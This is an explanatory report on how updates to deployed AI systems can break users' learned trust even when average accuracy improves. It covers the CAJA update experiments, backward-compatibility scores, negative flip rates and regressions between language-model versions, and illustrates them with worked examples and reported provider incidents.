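# Model updates, backward compatibility and the disruption of users' learned trust

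## What users learn about a system, and what an update changes

An update is any change to a deployed AI system that alters its outputs. Developers ship updates to fix faults, cut costs or add abilities, and they mostly judge the result by average performance on a set of tests. Over weeks or months, users learn which answers they can accept and which they should check. An update can make some of that knowledge false even when average performance improves.

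Software engineers call a new version of a program backward compatible if older software that depends on it still works. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) extends the term to machine-learning models that advise people, using an example from a hospital.

### The readmission example

A doctor decides which patients leaving the hospital should enter a costly support program that promises to reduce their chance of readmission. An AI system that predicts readmission with 95% accuracy advises her. After a year of working with it, she has learned that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a new classifier that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about the new errors, so she may take the wrong action for some of these patients.

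Bansal and colleagues give no breakdown by age, so the figures below are invented. The example has 1,000 patients, 40% of them elderly, and an old model that never erred on the elderly.

| Invented figures | Patients | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 400 | 0 | 20 (5%) |
| Younger | 600 | 50 (about 8%) | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 20 (2%) |

The update cuts overall error from 5% to 2% but raises error on elderly patients, where the doctor trusts the model, from 0 to 5%. Suppose she accepts its advice on every elderly patient and judges the younger ones correctly herself. The update then increases the number of errors that reach patients from 0 to 20. It also makes her work on the 600 younger patients unnecessary, because the new model makes no errors on them.

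The effect of the update depends on how many of the old model's 50 errors she used to catch. If she caught only half, 25 got past her, and the update is a small gain. With these numbers, the update does harm only if she used to catch more than 30. A careful user can therefore lose more from such a change than a careless one.

She will also be slow to find out. At an error rate of 5%, she has to see 14 elderly patients before it is more likely than not that the new model has erred on at least one of them. The system predicts readmission within 30 days, so she may wait up to a month to see whether a prediction was right. And if a patient joins the program and stays well, she cannot tell whether the program helped or the patient never needed it.

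### Mental models, error boundaries and reliance

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) defines a *mental model*, a term from cognitive science, as a simplified representation of the world that people use to process new information and make predictions. For an AI system, the mental model that matters most is the user's working belief about when the system will be right or wrong.

A user's mental model of a system is a belief about its error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this boundary as a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each input, depending on whether the model's output for that input is correct. The better-known decision boundary separates the inputs that receive one answer from those that receive another. The paper defines the mental model as a function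 of the same form, but over the features that the person can see. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his medication, which the records omit, while the system may have test results that she has not read. For that reason alone, her picture of its errors can be a little off even before an update.

Calibrated reliance means accepting a system's output where it is reliable and checking or rejecting it where it is not. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) notes that people have to know when to accept an output and when to override it, and that they use their mental models to decide. A user may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. After the update in the invented example, the doctor accepts wrong answers for elderly patients and rejects right ones for younger patients.

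Knowing a system's error boundary can be more useful than knowing when to switch the system off. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which researchers planted faults in AIs that fought simulated battles. In certain situations, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines, the AI would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy. Participants who understood the fault could place their own units to draw the enemy out of that quadrant, then use the AI as normal. This workaround is specific to one fault in one version, so an update that moves the fault makes it useless. The paper also suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may work better with a human partner than a more capable but less predictable one, though it offers this as advice to designers and not as a measured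 result.

### Why experience teaches kinds of case

*Beyond Accuracy* describes how one player of an online game learned an AI's error boundary. Players accepted or overrode the AI's verdict on whether an object was defective, and each choice brought an immediate gain or loss. The AI erred only on small circles. After a costly mistake, this player learned to override it on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles and learned to override those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, she worked out that the AI erred on small circles of any color. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Her rule was sometimes too narrow, but other players can form one that is too broad, for example by distrusting all small shapes.

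People can learn a system's pattern of failure from use. On average, players' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the rounds went on, but only when the AI's errors were confined to a recognizable kind of object. In one condition, the AI erred 85% of the time on the bad kind and 15% of the time on everything else, and the share of players who chose correctly stayed near half, with little improvement. The researchers hired 25 workers per condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, so typical users may learn more slowly.

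Users learn very little about a system's average accuracy from using it. Each piece of feedback concerns one case with visible features, and so does the next decision. To estimate the average, a user would have to keep count over a sample that resembles the developer's test set, and a doctor's own patients are seldom such a sample. When she does the task herself, she may never find out whether the system was right. An announcement that a new version is 98% accurate therefore doesn't tell her whether to rely on it for a particular patient. Average accuracy also doesn't determine how well she and the system will do together. Bansal and colleagues found that systems with the same accuracy led to different combined results for human and AI, depending on how simple and regular the errors were.

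### What can change in a deployed system

The hospital example swaps one classifier for another. A chatbot or coding assistant has more parts, and a change to any of them can shift the error boundary:

- Weights, the numbers that training sets. A provider can serve a newly trained version under the old name.
- Default reasoning effort, which governs how long a model works on a problem before it answers, unless the user picks another level.
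- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider places ahead of every conversation.
- Routing, the step that decides which of several models answers a given message.
- Serving infrastructure: the chips, compilers and load balancers that run the model. A fault there can alter answers while the weights stay the same.
- Full replacement, in which a provider withdraws one model and puts a different one in its place.

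Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in the spring of 2026. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking made the program appear frozen for some users. In its own tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent work with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped most final responses at 100 words. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with the line, but broader tests then showed a 3% drop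 on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule. Users trying to work out where the tool now failed faced three separate causes within seven weeks, none of which involved a change to the model's weights.

With routing, one product name can cover several models with different error boundaries. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model, a deeper reasoning model, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and the user's request. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models, so its choices can shift without a new release. Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model when it appeared in August 2025. That September,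 according to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI was also testing a router that sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model, and the switch was obvious only to users who asked about it.

Infrastructure faults can be just as hard to see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a period of poor answers to three bugs in the systems that serve Claude. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in load balancing. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a minority of users were affected much more than the rest. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions.

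An update can change a model without changing its name, as happened recently with GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free tier of OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI brought it to ChatGPT on October 7, 2026 and updated it on October 29 to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), the new version makes more factual errors than the earlier one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, average answer length fell by about 12%, and the score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. Replacing a model entirely is more visible but can be just as sudden. The software developer Willison (2025) recorded that when an account received GPT-5 in August 2025, it lost the older models with no transition period.

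### Silent updates and hosted models

A silent update is one that nobody tells users about. Sometimes the provider chooses not to tell them, and sometimes it doesn't know about the change either. For example, Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 bugs, and its staff could not at first tell the complaints from normal user feedback.

Announcements of updates vary in how much they tell users. Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in a dialog inside Claude Code, and most users kept the new default, but by mid-April 2026 Fortune (2026) was reporting accusations that the company lacked transparency. OpenAI announced the October change to GPT-6 Luna in its release notes and published the higher error rates in a technical addendum, which showed them in a chart but did not give the figures in the text. Users who read only that answers would be shorter had no reason to check them more often.

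A fuller announcement is hard to write. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) point out in *What Lies Beneath?* that people use models in ways developers never anticipated, where thorough testing is impractical and costly, and that updates are therefore often silent or barely explained. Retraining users instead is also hard, for reasons Bansal and colleagues list in their workshop paper: developers may push updates too often for busy experts to keep up, an update can change a classifier's behavior in arbitrarily many places, and it is often impossible to summarize the differences in a way a person could understand.

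A provider can change a model that runs on its servers at any time, while a model whose weights are stored on the user's own computer stays the same until the user replaces it. But owning a device does not guarantee that its software will stay the same. Mohanty and colleagues begin with a Tesla driver whose car swerved towards a highway median after an update to a new beta version of the driving software in September 2023.

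Some providers let customers of hosted models request a snapshot, a dated, fixed version of a model, by name. Microsoft's Azure face-recognition service kept a 2017 model available alongside its 2021 successor, which let Mohanty and colleagues compare the two. A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but the provider can still change the software around them. The spring 2026 changes to Claude Code did not affect developers who called Claude through Anthropic's API, but the 2025 bugs did. Those bugs were in routing and word selection, so a snapshot would presumably not have protected developers from them.

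### What a user can lose

An update can make users lose their knowledge of where the system makes mistakes, their working habits, and a familiar style of conversation. The following sections cover these in turn.

The doctor loses the first. It is the hardest loss to notice, because nothing looks different until a trusted answer turns out wrong.

Working habits include the prompts, settings and routines that a person has fitted to one version. Every model behaves slightly differently, so Anthropic starts tuning Claude Code some weeks before each new model comes out. Opus 4.7, for example, was wordier than its predecessor. Customers who have built their own prompts around the old model have to do the same work, often without the early start. Bug fixes can also affect settings. After fixing one of the 2025 bugs, Anthropic advised that in rare cases users might benefit from re-tuning top-p, a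 parameter that limits the model to its more probable next words.

Users complain most loudly when an assistant loses its familiar manner. In late 2026 OpenAI began to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, and early users objected that the assistant had turned stiff. TechRadar used one user's complaint as its headline, *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*. When the reporter asked "How are you?", Work mode replied with a polite sentence or two, while Chat mode joked about the week's AI news and added an emoji. Users also object when a model is replaced. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, the model's fans called its successor, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). People who post about such changes are a self-selected group, so the number of complaints is weak evidence of how many users mind.

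A single update can change more than one of these. A regular user of GPT-6 Luna could see from the first reply after October 29 that the answers had become shorter and plainer, but would take much longer to notice the higher rate of factual errors.

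## How a more accurate system can make its users' decisions worse

The doctor in the readmission example is imaginary, but in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) looked for the same harm in real people. They let paid online workers learn an AI's mistakes over many rounds of a game, then replaced the AI with a more accurate one.

### The CAJA game

The game, called CAJA, is the one in which a player learned to override the AI on small circles. For each box-like object on an imaginary assembly line, an AI teammate named Marvin recommends a label, defective or not defective. The player can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. The game then shows her what she has won or lost:

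| Player's choice | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +$0.04 | −$0.16 |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

The compute button represents doing the task oneself. A user who presses it loses no money but gives up the 4 cents she would have won if Marvin was right. The penalty is four times as large as the reward, to imitate high-stakes work.

CAJA assigns the correct labels at random, so nobody can become good at spotting defects. Players see features of each object such as its shape, color and size, but not its contents, while Marvin has access to all its features. The researchers told players how accurate Marvin was and how the payoffs worked, so players only had to learn which kinds of object Marvin got wrong. Bansal (2021) explains this artificial setup in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that contains the full study. A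 study of working professionals would largely measure how much they differ in expertise, and the researchers would have less control over the AI's performance.

With these payoffs, a player who doesn't know where Marvin makes mistakes gains nothing from its 80% accuracy. If she accepts everything, she wins 4 cents on each of 80 objects out of 100 and loses 16 cents on each of the other 20, which leaves her with zero. Computing everything also leaves her with zero, so she earns money only by knowing when to accept.

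The researchers also asked workers to describe when they thought Marvin was wrong. They graded the descriptions as correct, partial, unsure or wrong without looking at the scores. Workers with correct descriptions earned the most, and those with partial ones came second. Attentive workers would probably both describe the errors better and play better, so this comparison cannot fully separate knowledge of Marvin's errors from general care. However, the rules of the game leave few ways to score well without that knowledge.

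### The update at round 75

In the update experiment each game lasted 150 rounds. Marvin started at 80% accuracy, and at round 75 the researchers raised it to 85%. They divided the workers into three groups, which differed in where the new version erred:

- Same error boundary: Marvin still erred on the same kind of object, presumably less often.
- Compatible error boundary: the kind of object became narrower. A Marvin that used to err on blue squares might now err only on small blue squares, so it made no new mistakes.
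- Incompatible error boundary: three features again described the errors, but Marvin now erred on some objects that it used to get right.

The incompatible update pushed workers' scores below the level the researchers expected without an update, even though it made Marvin more accurate. The compatible update raised scores. Scores climbed while workers learned the original boundary, then leveled off. The update disrupted them, and they leveled off again once workers had learned the new boundary.

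The evidence for this result is weaker than it looks. Neither the workshop paper nor the thesis gives the number of workers in the update experiment, the size of the drop in cents, or a significance test. The related experiments on mental models kept only about 19 workers per condition. According to Bansal, the no-update comparison extends scores from an earlier experiment, assuming workers had stopped improving by round 75, rather than measuring a group that played 150 rounds with an unchanged Marvin. The comparison understates the harm if workers would have kept improving, and overstates it if they would have grown bored and careless.

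### What the payoffs imply

Higher accuracy can lower a player's earnings, as the idealized figures below illustrate. They are calculated from the game's payoffs alone, not from the workers' results. They assume that the player knows exactly where the old Marvin errs and that the update is incompatible in the worst way, with all its new errors on objects where she used to trust Marvin.

| Situation | Accepts, Marvin right | Accepts, Marvin wrong | Computes | Cents per round |
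|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, perfect knowledge | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Before the update, accepts everything | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Compatible update, keeps old rule | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Incompatible update, keeps old rule | 65% | 15% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Incompatible update, accepts everything | 85% | 15% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Either update, perfect knowledge again | 85% | 0% | 15% | 3.4 |

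Before the update, she accepts on 80% of objects, wins every time and averages 3.2 cents a round. After the incompatible update, she still accepts on the same 80%, but she now wins 4 cents on 65% of rounds and loses 16 cents on 15%, so she averages 2.6 − 2.4 = 0.2 cents. She also keeps computing the other 20%, where Marvin no longer makes mistakes. Once she learns the new boundary, she averages 3.4 cents a round.

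Accepting a recommendation makes money on average only when Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. Among the objects on which she trusts Marvin, its accuracy has fallen from 100% to about 81% (65 out of 80), so accepting now earns her almost nothing. A player who had learned nothing and accepted every recommendation would go from earning nothing to earning 1 cent a round on average, more than the expert now earns.

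She would have to relearn very quickly for the update to leave her better off by the end of the game. Each round she plays by the old rule costs her 3 cents compared with no update, and each round after relearning gains her 0.2 cents, so she needs 15 rounds after relearning to make up for one before it. With 75 rounds left, playing just five by the old rule would leave her slightly worse off than if Marvin had never changed. She would see, on average, fewer than one of the new errors in those five rounds.

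An update can also be partly incompatible, with some errors where the user already expects them and others among objects on which she trusts the system. Each percentage point of new error among the trusted objects costs her 0.2 cents a round until she adapts, because on one round in a hundred she loses a 4-cent reward and pays a 16-cent penalty. The five-point rise in accuracy is also worth 0.2 cents a round once she has learned the new boundary, so one point of new error cancels the whole benefit until she notices it. This could realistically happen, since the same researchers found that ordinary retraining often makes classifiers fail on cases they used to get right.

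The harm depends heavily on the penalty for accepting a wrong answer. If that penalty were 4 cents rather than 16, the worst-case update would lower her earnings from 3.2 cents to 2.0 instead of 0.2. The same update could therefore do serious damage in a hospital but be only a nuisance in a tool that suggests film titles.

### Which errors people can learn

How long the harm lasts depends partly on how easily users can learn the new errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary parsimonious if it is simple to describe. A readmission system that errs on older patients with high blood pressure has a fairly parsimonious boundary. If it also errs on younger patients with low blood pressure, the doctor has to learn two patterns. In CAJA, players scored higher when one combination of features (such as red squares) covered all of Marvin's errors than when it took two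 (such as red squares and small circles). The colors and shapes varied between players so that one especially noticeable feature would not decide the result.

Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose from three to six. With more features, each mistake has more possible explanations. If every feature had two values, there would be 12 possible two-feature patterns with three features and 60 with six.

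The evidence is less clear on how many features a single pattern should have. Bansal and colleagues state in their workshop paper that boundaries with fewer features are easier to learn. But in *Beyond Accuracy*, when the number of visible features was fixed, players scored higher if the pattern had more features, which the researchers attribute to the errors becoming more specific. The two findings may not conflict, because a high score does not necessarily mean that players found the pattern easily, but "simple errors are better" is still only a rough guide.

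Random errors are a bigger obstacle. The researchers tried versions of Marvin that erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of one kind of object and never on anything else. Scores were lower when the errors were less regular, but workers still improved with practice. Scores fell much further when the 85% version also erred on 15% of everything else. The payoffs help to explain why. Even a worker who has understood the pattern earns only 1 cent on average by accepting an answer with an 85% chance of being right, and she loses 16 cents on about one in seven of those answers.

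Errors can look random for several reasons. A developer may choose a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong. The user may not see the information, such as a test result, that separates one case from another. Chance also plays some part in whether a patient returns to the hospital.

An update can therefore leave users worse off even after they relearn when to trust the system. Suppose the old Marvin errs only on one recognizable kind of object, which makes up 20% of the total, and the new Marvin errs on 15% of objects with no pattern. A player's best strategy with the new version is to accept every recommendation, which earns 1 cent a round on average, down from 3.2 cents with the old one. With these payoffs, a system whose errors follow no pattern has to be 96% accurate to earn her as much as an 80% accurate system whose errors she can predict.

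Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers choosing between two models to weigh a small loss of accuracy against the mistakes users will make when a model's errors are harder to predict. Bansal's thesis also shows formally that, in a simple setting, a model trained to account for the user's mental model can produce better results for the user and model together than the most accurate model.

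### How far the result applies

CAJA leaves out much that happens when people use AI at work. Players can check Marvin's answer only by redoing the whole task. Bansal points out that mental models may not be needed where a person can quickly confirm a recommendation. A programmer can do this by running a test on code an assistant writes, at least for faults the test would catch. The update result is most relevant where checking is slow or difficult, as it is for a doctor who has to decide today whether a patient is likely to return within a month.

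The compute button is also never wrong. A doctor who overrides a system may make her own mistake, so knowing when to override is worth less to her than to a player in the game. The difference depends on how often she is right in the cases the system gets wrong.

Feedback in CAJA is immediate and monetary, which makes relearning about as easy as it can be. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* shows how quickly people adjust under somewhat less favorable conditions. Its 203 workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and, after each set, estimated how many a teammate had got right. The teammate was a language model for some workers and another person for others. Workers who saw the true scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated accurate AI teammates about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than equally accurate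 humans.

Workers who got no feedback expected the AI to beat their own score by 3 points on average, and a human teammate to beat it by 0.8. The AI did not change during this study, so the results show how people first learn about an AI, not how they relearn after an update. But if users start with expectations this high and rarely find out whether an answer was right, they have little reason to become suspicious after an update.

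The CAJA experiment also included only one update, and neither published account mentions whether the game warned players about it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users who cannot see what an update has changed will take longer to correct their mental models. They may also defer to the new version because they are tired or assume that the latest model must be better. According to the paper, performance usually drops substantially after an update and then gradually returns to its earlier level. In the payoff calculation, the player ends up slightly above her earlier level only if she learns the new boundary perfectly.

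### Later experiments with language models

Direct replications of the update experiment and experiments that change a language model during use and then measure users' decisions are both hard to find. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors. The later studies each test part of the explanation.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) provides the closest support for the central claim. It collected data on how people generalize from a model's performance on one question to its likely performance on others, and found that these generalizations were predictable. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people's expectations did not match the models' real strengths. An incompatible update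 creates the same mismatch, though in this study it came from people's general expectations and not from long experience with an older version.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how strongly people react to errors they have just seen. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The price was drawn at random to encourage honest answers. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

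If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they saw, using it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. That value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. Having to write their own instructions for the tool gave participants some reason to bid low throughout, but it does not explain why the number of failures had so little effect on their bids. People who react this weakly to errors they see would probably also adjust slowly after an update.

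Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. They suggest that reliance depends separately on whether a tool's failures match what people already expect and on how clearly people can see where the failures lie. A calculator is very unlike a person, yet people rely on it without hesitation because its behavior is predictable. If this is right, an update has to leave users able to tell where the system's errors are, but those errors don't have to resemble a human's. The experiment did not vary how easily people could learn the pattern of failures, and the researchers recommend that future work do so.

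Two other studies look at what happens when people use a newer model, but neither measures the harm from outdated trust. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), 2,059 people tried to reproduce a picture with one of OpenAI's image generators, either DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of DALL-E 3. The researchers assigned the models at random without telling participants which one they had, which allows a clean comparison. But each person used only one model, so nobody had habits from an older version to unlearn.

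*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 users who had more than three sessions with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and suggests that a new model may set off a fresh period of exploration. These users chose to switch models, so they knew about the change. The logs also don't show whether users accepted wrong answers, only how they phrased their requests.

Chatbot users may also lack a single mental model for an update to break. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) found that participants did not hold a stable picture of the language models they used. One treated the language model as a calculator, which made using it in research defensible, because treating it as an independent collaborator would have broken academic norms. The study concludes that such shifts help people keep using a tool despite its flaws, and it challenges the idea that users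 steadily refine one mental model as they gain experience. But these shifting pictures mostly concern what the system is, whereas a CAJA player's mental model concerns when the system errs. Someone could alternate between calling a chatbot a calculator and a colleague and still know that it gets citations wrong.

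## Counting what an update breaks

A small rise in average accuracy can hide many new errors, because the errors an update fixes offset the ones it introduces. To find the new errors, a developer has to run both versions on the same test inputs and compare their answers one by one. Researchers summarize this comparison with several metrics that are easy to confuse.

### Compatible updates and the compatibility score

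Bansal and colleagues first define compatibility for a single user. An update is *locally compatible* with her mental model if the new version is right wherever she trusts the system and the old version was right. If m(x) means that she trusts the system on input x, the condition is:

For every x: if m(x), and the old version is right on x, then the new version is right on x.

New errors on inputs where she never trusted the system do not break this condition. But the developer of a widely used system can't track every user's mental model or give each user a different version. The paper therefore adds a stricter condition that leaves the user out. An update is *globally compatible* if it gets right everything the old version got right:

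For every x: if the old version is right on x, then the new version is right on x.

A globally compatible update is locally compatible with any mental model. Few real updates achieve this, so developers need to know how far an update falls short. The compatibility score C is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (inputs that both versions get right) ÷ (inputs that the old version gets right)

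C is 1 if the update adds no new errors, and 0 only if the new version fails on everything the old one got right. The workshop paper mistakenly states that C is 0 if all the errors are new. In the invented readmission figures, the old model was right about 950 patients, including all 20 that the new model gets wrong. All of the new model's errors are therefore new, but C is 930 ÷ 950, or about 0.98.

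Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, define a measure, "backward error compatibility", that does fall to 0 in this case. It is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. They recommend reporting it together with C, because C stays high for any very accurate new version, even if all its remaining errors are new to users.

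### Two negative flip rates

Later research mostly counts the answers an update loses. A negative flip is an input that the old version answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly, and a positive flip is the reverse. Two different measures go by the name "negative flip rate". Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers, divide the flips by all test inputs. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the old version's correct answers:

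Rate over all inputs = negative flips ÷ all inputs

Rate over the old version's correct answers = negative flips ÷ inputs that the old version gets right

The new version either keeps or loses each of the old version's correct answers, so C, the share it keeps, equals 1 minus the share it loses. Multiplying the share it loses by the old version's accuracy gives the share of all inputs that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

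The two rates can differ widely. Sheng and Lu compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, two of Meta's open-weight language models, on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They found 277 negative flips, which is 9.2% of all the questions but 29.1% of the 951 that Llama 3 had got right. The 29.1% is closer to what a user loses if she has learned which answers to trust. The 9.2% is a share of all the questions, as accuracy is, so subtracting it from the rate of positive flips gives the change in accuracy.

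### A worked example

Suppose the old version is right on 80% of inputs and the new one on 85%, as in the CAJA game. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so knowing whether the old version was right on an input does not help predict whether the new one will be.

| Share of all inputs | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 68% | 12% | 80% |
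| Old version wrong | 17% | 3% | 20% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, and the two versions' errors are independent. Negative flips, which the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, make up 0.80 × 0.15, or 12% of all inputs. Positive flips, the reverse, make up 0.20 × 0.85, or 17%. The difference is the 5-point gain in accuracy. Both versions are right on 68% of inputs, so C, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, is 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. Users therefore lose 15% of the answers they could previously rely on. When errors are independent, C always equals the new version's accuracy.

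Very different updates can produce these same two accuracies. If the new version only fixes old errors, there are no negative flips and C is 1. If all its errors fall on inputs that the old version got right, negative flips reach 15% of all inputs and C falls to 65 ÷ 80, or about 0.81. C can only reach 0 if the two accuracies add up to 100% or less.

Real versions usually share many errors, partly because developers train them on much of the same data. To measure this overlap, Yan and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the number that independent errors would produce. They trained the same small image classifier twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Each version misclassified about 30% of the test images, so independent errors would have produced negative flips on about 21% of them. The actual rate was 6.4%, roughly 30% of the rate expected from independent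 errors.

Even so, when the researchers replaced this classifier with a larger one, 4.9% of the images became negative flips, which is more than the 4.4-point drop in the error rate.

### What ordinary retraining breaks

Bansal and colleagues concluded in 2019 that standard training does not produce compatible updates. They tested it on three high-stakes prediction tasks: whether a convict will commit another crime, whether a borrower will fail to repay, and whether a patient will die in the hospital. For each task they trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

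The table shows their results for two kinds of classifier. The ROC score is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen positive case (such as a patient who dies) than for a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Task | Classifier | Old ROC score | New ROC score | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
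| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital death | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital death | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The most striking result came from using logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict hospital deaths. The ROC score rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version misclassified 60% of the cases that the old one had classified correctly. The neural network improved by more on the same task and kept 76% of its correct answers, so a model can improve a lot without losing most of them.

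The experiment probably overstates the effect of updating a mature product, because developers rarely start such an update from a model trained on 200 examples. The ROC score measures how well a model ranks cases, while C is based on yes-or-no answers. If C is 0.40, the new version can be more accurate than the old one only if the old one was right on at most about 62% of cases. For hospital deaths, the new version may therefore have given fewer correct answers even though it ranked cases better.

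Retraining can cause flips even when the developer changes nothing on purpose. Srivastava and colleagues trained 25 pairs of credit-risk classifiers on the same 6,000 examples, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. The classifiers averaged about 70.5% accuracy, but the second of each pair misclassified 5.5% of the cases the first had classified correctly. About a fifth of its errors were new. The flips differed from pair to pair, and the researchers estimated that about 800 of the 1,973 test cases could flip in one pair or another.

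Yan and colleagues report something similar for a much larger network. Two copies trained from different starting points both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. Assuming that half of these differences were negative flips, they estimated a negative flip rate of 5.2% of all inputs. To find out what new training data has broken, a developer should therefore first measure how many answers change when the model is retrained on the old data.

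### Language-model updates in 2026

Some flips between two versions of a language model are due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tries to separate chance from real change by applying the Reliable Change Index to each test question. Clinical psychologists use this index to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain.

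He compared two pairs of models: Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, from Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The questions came in equal numbers from physics, law, psychology and economics. A question's score is the share of the ten answers that were right. To estimate the measurement error, Cacioli repeatedly split each set of ten answers into random halves and checked how well they agreed. The index is then:

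RCI = (new score − old score) ÷ standard error of the difference

A question has reliably improved if the index is above 1.96 and reliably worsened if it is below −1.96. For both pairs, either result required a change of at least two answers out of ten.

| Update | Accuracy | Reliably improved | Reliably worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% of questions | 10.3% of questions |
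| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% of questions | 12.7% of questions |

The gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points were therefore the net result of much larger changes in both directions. Results on most questions stayed the same, largely because both versions were always right or always wrong. The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and improved in the other three. Someone who switched to Qwen 3 for its higher average score would have received worse answers to legal questions.

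Developers often compare versions using a single greedy run, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. For the Llama pair, greedy runs missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the index classed as changed. They also flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change on the index.

The study covers only two updates to small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on one graphics card, and Cacioli leaves open whether larger models behave the same way. Some of the changes are also regression toward the mean, since a new version can't do better on a question the old one always got right, or worse on one it always got wrong. Among the questions that could show a change, Llama 3 had got 187 right at least eight times out of ten. The updated version did worse on 105 of these and better on none. Cacioli accepts that regression explains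 this pattern, but argues that it can't explain why one model family got worse at physics and the other at law.

The index also applies one error estimate to every question, although luck affects scores most when a model is right about half the time. If both versions had a 50% chance of getting a question right, their scores would still differ by two or more answers in about half of all comparisons. Some of the "reliable" changes are therefore probably luck, and the 42% figure may be too high because it assumes the index is always right. Cacioli reports that estimating the error separately by difficulty flagged more questions. The Qwen changes are harder to attribute to luck, since the median change among flagged questions was nine answers out of ten.

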